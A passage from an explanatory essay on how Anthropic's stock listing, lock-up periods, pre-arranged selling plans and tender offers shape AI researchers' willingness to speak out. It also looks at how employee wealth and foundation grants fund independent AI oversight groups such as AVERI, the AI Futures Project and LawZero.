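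Employees also gained a little influence that doesn't depend on keeping their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) created a class of stock for employees other than the founders that pays nothing but carries a vote on certain limited matters. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions, so the employees' votes don't replace the ability to object.

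### Sales arranged in advance

Anthropic requires most staff to arrange their later sales in advance, which can add to the delay. Mint reported that employees can set up a selling plan only during a five-day window around each set of quarterly results, and for many the 60-day wait starts then. A researcher who set up her plan around the annual results could probably start selling her remaining vested shares when the lock-up ends in May. If she used the next window instead, she would have to wait until about July.

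Only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans. The figure is from a report by the law firm Gibson Dunn, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn cited in July, when Anthropic was still considering the idea. Citing The Information, the site said Anthropic wanted the plans to spread out employees' sales, so that they wouldn't depress the share price, and to let it keep sharing information freely with its staff, to whom Dario Amodei gives long talks twice a month.

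That openness helps anyone who might object to the company's plans, since she has to hear about them first. But it can also keep her from selling shares. American law forbids her to trade on important information that the company hasn't published, and she can't set up a new selling plan while she has it. If she learns in April 2027 that a model has a serious undisclosed flaw, she may be unable to arrange any sales until the flaw becomes public or stops mattering to investors.

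A plan she set up before April would keep running and could sell her shares while she decided what to do about the flaw. A researcher who thinks she might one day want to speak out would therefore do better to arrange her sales before she finds anything to speak out about.

### Waiting for the next sale

Tender offers can lead an employee to put off criticizing her company for years. If the company lets staff sell a fifth of their remaining shares each year, an employee who sells the maximum each time still has about a third of her original holding after five years. She always has another sale to wait for, and the company can exclude her from it. Suppose she owns $5 million in vested shares, expects to sell $1 million of them in three months, and thinks public criticism would create a one in five chance of being excluded. Speaking now has an expected cost of $200,000 from that sale alone,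 so she may decide to wait, and a year later she will have the same reason to wait again.

A lock-up gives much less reason for silence, because it ends on a known date and covers former employees too. If Anthropic dismissed the invented researcher in January, the published terms would still let her sell vested shares after the annual results. She might still wait until she has sold them before speaking, in case her criticism lowers the price. At $83 a share, the 35% she could sell then is worth about $8.6 million, and a 5% fall in the price would cost her $430,000. Few people think one employee's post would lower the price that much, but because the wait is only a couple of months, even a small worry may be enough to keep her quiet.

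Investors may react less harshly to bad news about the pace of AI than employees fear. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another AktienCheck article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 16% on 30 November after the company said it was pausing pretraining of its next model until at least January. Amodei called the pause a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. The shares joined a major international index the same day, which forced some funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how investors would have reacted to the pause alone. Announcing its own pause also makes a company look responsible, unlike an employee's accusation of recklessness. Still, the rise suggests that not every sign of slowing down would wipe out employees' fortunes.

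OpenAI's researchers have more reason than Anthropic's to wait before speaking out. OpenAI filed draft paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but was still private when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal article published in the Hindustan Times, said that Anthropic's success increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly. If OpenAI listed in March 2027 with a six-month lock-up, a researcher who wanted to sell freely before speaking would have to keep quiet until September. Before the listing, she could sell shares in a tender offer only with the company's permission.

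On Anthropic's first day of trading, Jacob Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI systems, according to the Hindustan Times. Such a ban could badly damage the value of his OpenAI shares before he could sell them on the stock market.

### Who leaves after a listing

No one yet knows how many of Anthropic's researchers will resign as they sell their shares, but economists have studied earlier listings. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew, using applications from 1985 to 2003. Simply comparing listed companies with private ones would be misleading, because companies often list when they are already changing in other ways.

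A company was more likely to withdraw its application to list if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after it applied, even if nothing about its research had changed. Bernstein used these movements to separate the effect of listing from the differences between companies that chose to list and those that didn't.

Shai Bernstein found that inventors were more likely to leave companies that went public. The companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited the new patents about 40% less. The inventors who stayed also did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

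Inventors may have left because the listing let them sell their shares, which removed a reason to stay. They may also have left because the work became duller. Bernstein found that patent quality fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and such executives have less to fear from impatient shareholders. This suggests that stock-market pressure changed the research itself. A safety researcher might likewise resign from a newly listed AI company if she thought it had begun timing model releases to suit its quarterly results.

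In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie studied where employees go when they leave. They made a similar comparison but used American census records that link workers to employers, so they could follow ordinary staff as well as inventors. Listings led more employees to leave for start-ups but didn't affect departures to established companies.

The study attributed this largely to wealth. A start-up may fail within a year, and someone who has just sold a block of shares can afford to take that risk or put her own money into the business. This is good evidence that money from shares makes people more willing to take financial risks, as the argument that wealth frees researchers requires. It also fits the finding from the semiconductor industry that options discourage people from joining rivals more than from founding companies.

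But people can leave an employer without dissenting. In both studies, an inventor who resigned in disgust would look the same as one who left to start a software business, and surely far more did the latter. An employee who uses her new wealth to start a business like Ho's may never criticize the AI laboratories, and she has a new reason not to, because they are now her customers.

Under Anthropic's lock-up, employees will be able to sell another 35% of their holdings on a known day in early 2027. Researchers could measure dissent directly by counting how many employees sign critical letters or publish warnings in the months before and after. They would need to compare Anthropic with OpenAI over the same period, because an alarming incident or a new model could make people at both companies speak out. If criticism rose only at Anthropic, secure wealth would be a plausible cause. A rise in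 resignations without a rise in criticism would show only that people had been waiting for their money.

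## Whether researchers' wealth pays for independent work

A researcher who has sold some of her shares can keep her job and fund people outside the company to examine it, rather than criticise it herself. This work needs little money by the industry's standards. At the listing price, 1% of what Anthropic's employees held would be worth $2.3 billion, far more than the best-known organisations run by former laboratory staff have raised.

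### The AI Futures Project and AVERI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who kept his vested OpenAI units after refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and advice for governments. In spring 2025 it needed between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to continue until the end of 2026, depending on how many people it hired. By September it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to charities, and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025).

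The New York Times estimated in 2024 that Kokotajlo's units were worth $1.7 million, which is less than the smallest of those budgets. They are probably worth several times that now. But the AI Futures Project says its money comes mainly from the fund and one major individual donor, whom it doesn't name. That donor may have grown rich from AI shares or from something else.

At least one laboratory employee gave money to the project. Neel Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, made what he called a token donation. He thought the project could win attention partly because Kokotajlo was known as a whistleblower "who tried to walk away from large amounts of money". Kokotajlo's willingness to give up that money may have done more to fund the project than the money itself did.

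Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. AVERI studies how independent auditors could check AI companies' claims about safety and security. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

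AVERI is the clearest example of AI company staff paying for outside scrutiny. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage thanked several donors who were current or former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives. He told Kahn that such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He didn't name them or disclose how much they gave. Their anonymity protects those who still work at the companies. Brundage could be one of the former employees.

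His other funders included Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. The insurer has a commercial reason to help because it writes standards that auditors could check.

The table lists money the organisations have received separately from money that people have promised or requested. For comparison, it includes Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero and the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

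| Organisation | Sought or promised | Raised or granted | Gifts from AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A match for the next $500,000 in donations | $4.49 million, announced in September 2025 | A token gift from Nanda; the main donor is unnamed |
| AVERI | $13 million sought | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Several, of undisclosed size |
| LawZero | More than $200 million from Canada and Germany | About $30 million from its first donors in 2025 | None known |
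| Epoch AI | No target given | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 | None known |

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists only donations of $70,000 or more, so smaller gifts from laboratory staff would not appear by name. Even so, that single grant was three times what AVERI had raised from all its donors by January. Foundations seem to pay for much more of this work than researchers do.

Savings may support researchers while they set up an organization, and this help doesn't appear in lists of funders. Brundage launched AVERI more than a year after leaving OpenAI. Someone with a few hundred thousand dollars in cash can spend a year looking for donors and colleagues without drawing a salary.

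The same wealth also makes independent work more expensive. AVERI plans to spend about $464,000 per person per year on pay and all other costs, while OpenAI's employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares alone in 2025. Kahn noted that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge needed for auditing, and the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

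### What eight former employees said about money

On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a summary of the interviews by the Chinese commentary channel 不懂经 (2026), highlighted the magazine's remark that Kokotajlo had kept his equity. It concluded that there was no need to treat those who leave as saints who gave up everything they owned.

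In that summary, the interviewees talk more about lost trust in their employers than about pay. One compared leaving a laboratory to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. According to the summary, people who leave lose computing power, inside information and colleagues as well as pay and shares. Donations can replace some of the computing power, but not the inside information.

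Some of the eight left because they thought they could study unemployment and the wider effects of AI better from outside. Jacob Coxon had no such project. He said the first three steps of his plan were not wanting to take part, resigning, and probably telling people, and that he had no idea what the fourth was, so the chance of paid independent work can't have been much of a reason for him to leave.

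### How employees give shares away

American employees often give shares through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The charity legally owns the donated shares and can sell them without paying tax on the gain. An employee who has held her shares for more than a year can usually deduct their market value from her taxable income, within limits. She later recommends which organisations should receive the money.

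Suppose she has shares worth $1 million that cost her almost nothing. If she lives in California and sells them first, she might have about $630,000 left to give after tax. If she gives the shares themselves, the whole $1 million can go to charity. The AI Futures Project accepts gifts through the main providers of such funds.

American law sets no deadline for the money to leave the fund. An employee may pledge shares in 2026, transfer them in 2027 and still not have chosen a recipient in 2030. A large pledge total is therefore very weak evidence of how much any working organisation has received.

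The largest pledges come from Anthropic. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all its founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had separately pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If each of the seven founders has the $20 billion stake assumed earlier, they would give away about $16 billion each, or more than $110 billion in total. But they can still choose when to give the money and to whom.

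Anthropic's matching scheme could turn one employee's gift into enough money to pay for AVERI's two-year plan almost four times over. The invented researcher joined in January 2024, early enough for the three-to-one match that Mint described. If the scheme counted everything she had vested at the listing, she could pledge half, worth $12.3 million, and the company would add $36.9 million, for a total of $49.2 million.

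The money that staff give through the scheme needn't go to AI causes, and many will prefer to fight malaria or reduce the suffering of farm animals. Even those who care most about AI may support technical research that their employer welcomes. A donor-advised fund can't pay for election campaigns, so a researcher who wants to elect politicians who favour regulation has to use after-tax money.

OpenAI's staff had to wait longer to donate their equity. In November 2025 The Verge reported that the company would let current and former employees do so, which some had wanted for years. A private company can therefore delay its employees' gifts to its critics as well as their share sales.

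### Whether the gifts bind those who receive them

An organisation that relies on gifts of shares from AI company employees loses income when the shares fall. If its own criticism could cause the fall, its director has some of the same reasons to keep quiet as an employee with unvested stock.

This objection is weak against a group that wants better tests, but much stronger against one that wants development to stop. Suppose a group spends $6.5 million a year, as AVERI plans to, and gets half of it from Anthropic employees who each donate a fixed number of shares every year. A damning report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the group $162,500, or 2.5% of its budget. Few directors would suppress a report to save that much. But if the group campaigned successfully for a ban on self-improving AI, and the ban halved the share price, it would lose $1.6 million, a quarter of its budget.

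If an employee who gives an organisation $2 million a year stops because she thinks one of its reports was unfair to her colleagues, the organisation loses more than it would if her company's share price halved. The director might avoid critical reports even if she never threatens to stop giving, because he knows she decides each year whether to give again. This would be hard to detect, because there would be no record of a report that nobody wrote.

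However, someone who pays for criticism of her own employer presumably wants it published. The employees who gave to AVERI knew that it wanted outsiders to check their companies' work. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic researcher who wrote that he would give up his equity for a slightly better chance of human survival, would probably not withdraw a donation because the company's shares had fallen. An organisation is more likely to lose donations from people who hold moderate views and give partly because they are proud of where they work.

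A charity can remove part of the problem by selling donated shares as soon as any lock-up allows, because the company can then no longer reduce what the charity received. This protects the current year's budget but not next year's gifts. An endowment would protect both. At a withdrawal rate of 5% a year, $130 million would fund an organisation of AVERI's planned size indefinitely. That sum is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic's staff held at the listing. But donors would have to give up their influence to provide an endowment, and many like to see results before they give more.

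Having many donors also helps, as long as their fortunes don't rise and fall together. Ten donors who all work at Anthropic, for example, would all become poorer if the company's value fell. Brundage says no single donor provides most of AVERI's money. Austin Chen, who approved the AI Futures Project's appeal on the funding site Manifund, expected large funders to support the project but thought independent gifts were useful "for diversifying funding streams". Such gifts are usually small, though. One supporter gave $102 and explained that he couldn't afford $202.

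Foundation money can also depend on AI shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. If they or their foundations still hold those shares, the AI Futures Project, AVERI and Epoch AI all depend partly on Anthropic's share price, even without donations from employees.

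So far this doesn't seem to have made Kokotajlo cautious. He put the chance of things going horribly wrong at 70% while Tallinn's fund was one of his main supporters. Tallinn has worried publicly about AI for years and signed a call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful systems, so he may have been paying for warnings like this.

### Groups that refuse the money

Some organisations limit their dependence on companies by refusing or capping corporate money. AI Now, a policy institute that criticises the power of large technology firms, has accepted no corporate donations since it became independent in 2022. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, takes no money from industry, according to its *Support Us* page. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf,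 to 10% of its yearly total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

These rules cover money from companies, and it is less clear how they apply to an Anthropic engineer who personally gives $5 million in shares. She isn't a corporate donor, and her donor-advised fund doesn't act for Anthropic, so FAR.AI's limit as worded probably wouldn't count her gift. A group that wanted no financial interest in AI shares would need to ask where each donor's wealth came from, including the wealth behind any foundation that funds it.

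AVERI also depends on the companies for things other than money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. More importantly, the audits Brundage wants require deep access to unpublished information, which the companies can refuse to give however rich the auditor is. He has suggested a body for AI like the one American lawmakers created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. That body can fine auditors, and it gets most of its income from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an unhappy donor can't cut off its funding.

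Governments are currently the main alternative. The Canadian and German money for LawZero is about 15 times AVERI's target, and none of it depends on a laboratory's share price. LawZero's first donors in 2025 included Tallinn, but the new money is several times what those donors gave in total. Bengio wrote that LawZero answers to no shareholders, but it has to keep two governments satisfied, and either could lose interest after an election or press it to help build up a national AI industry. He also wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more, without naming the source. Anthropic's founders are among the few private donors who could give that much.
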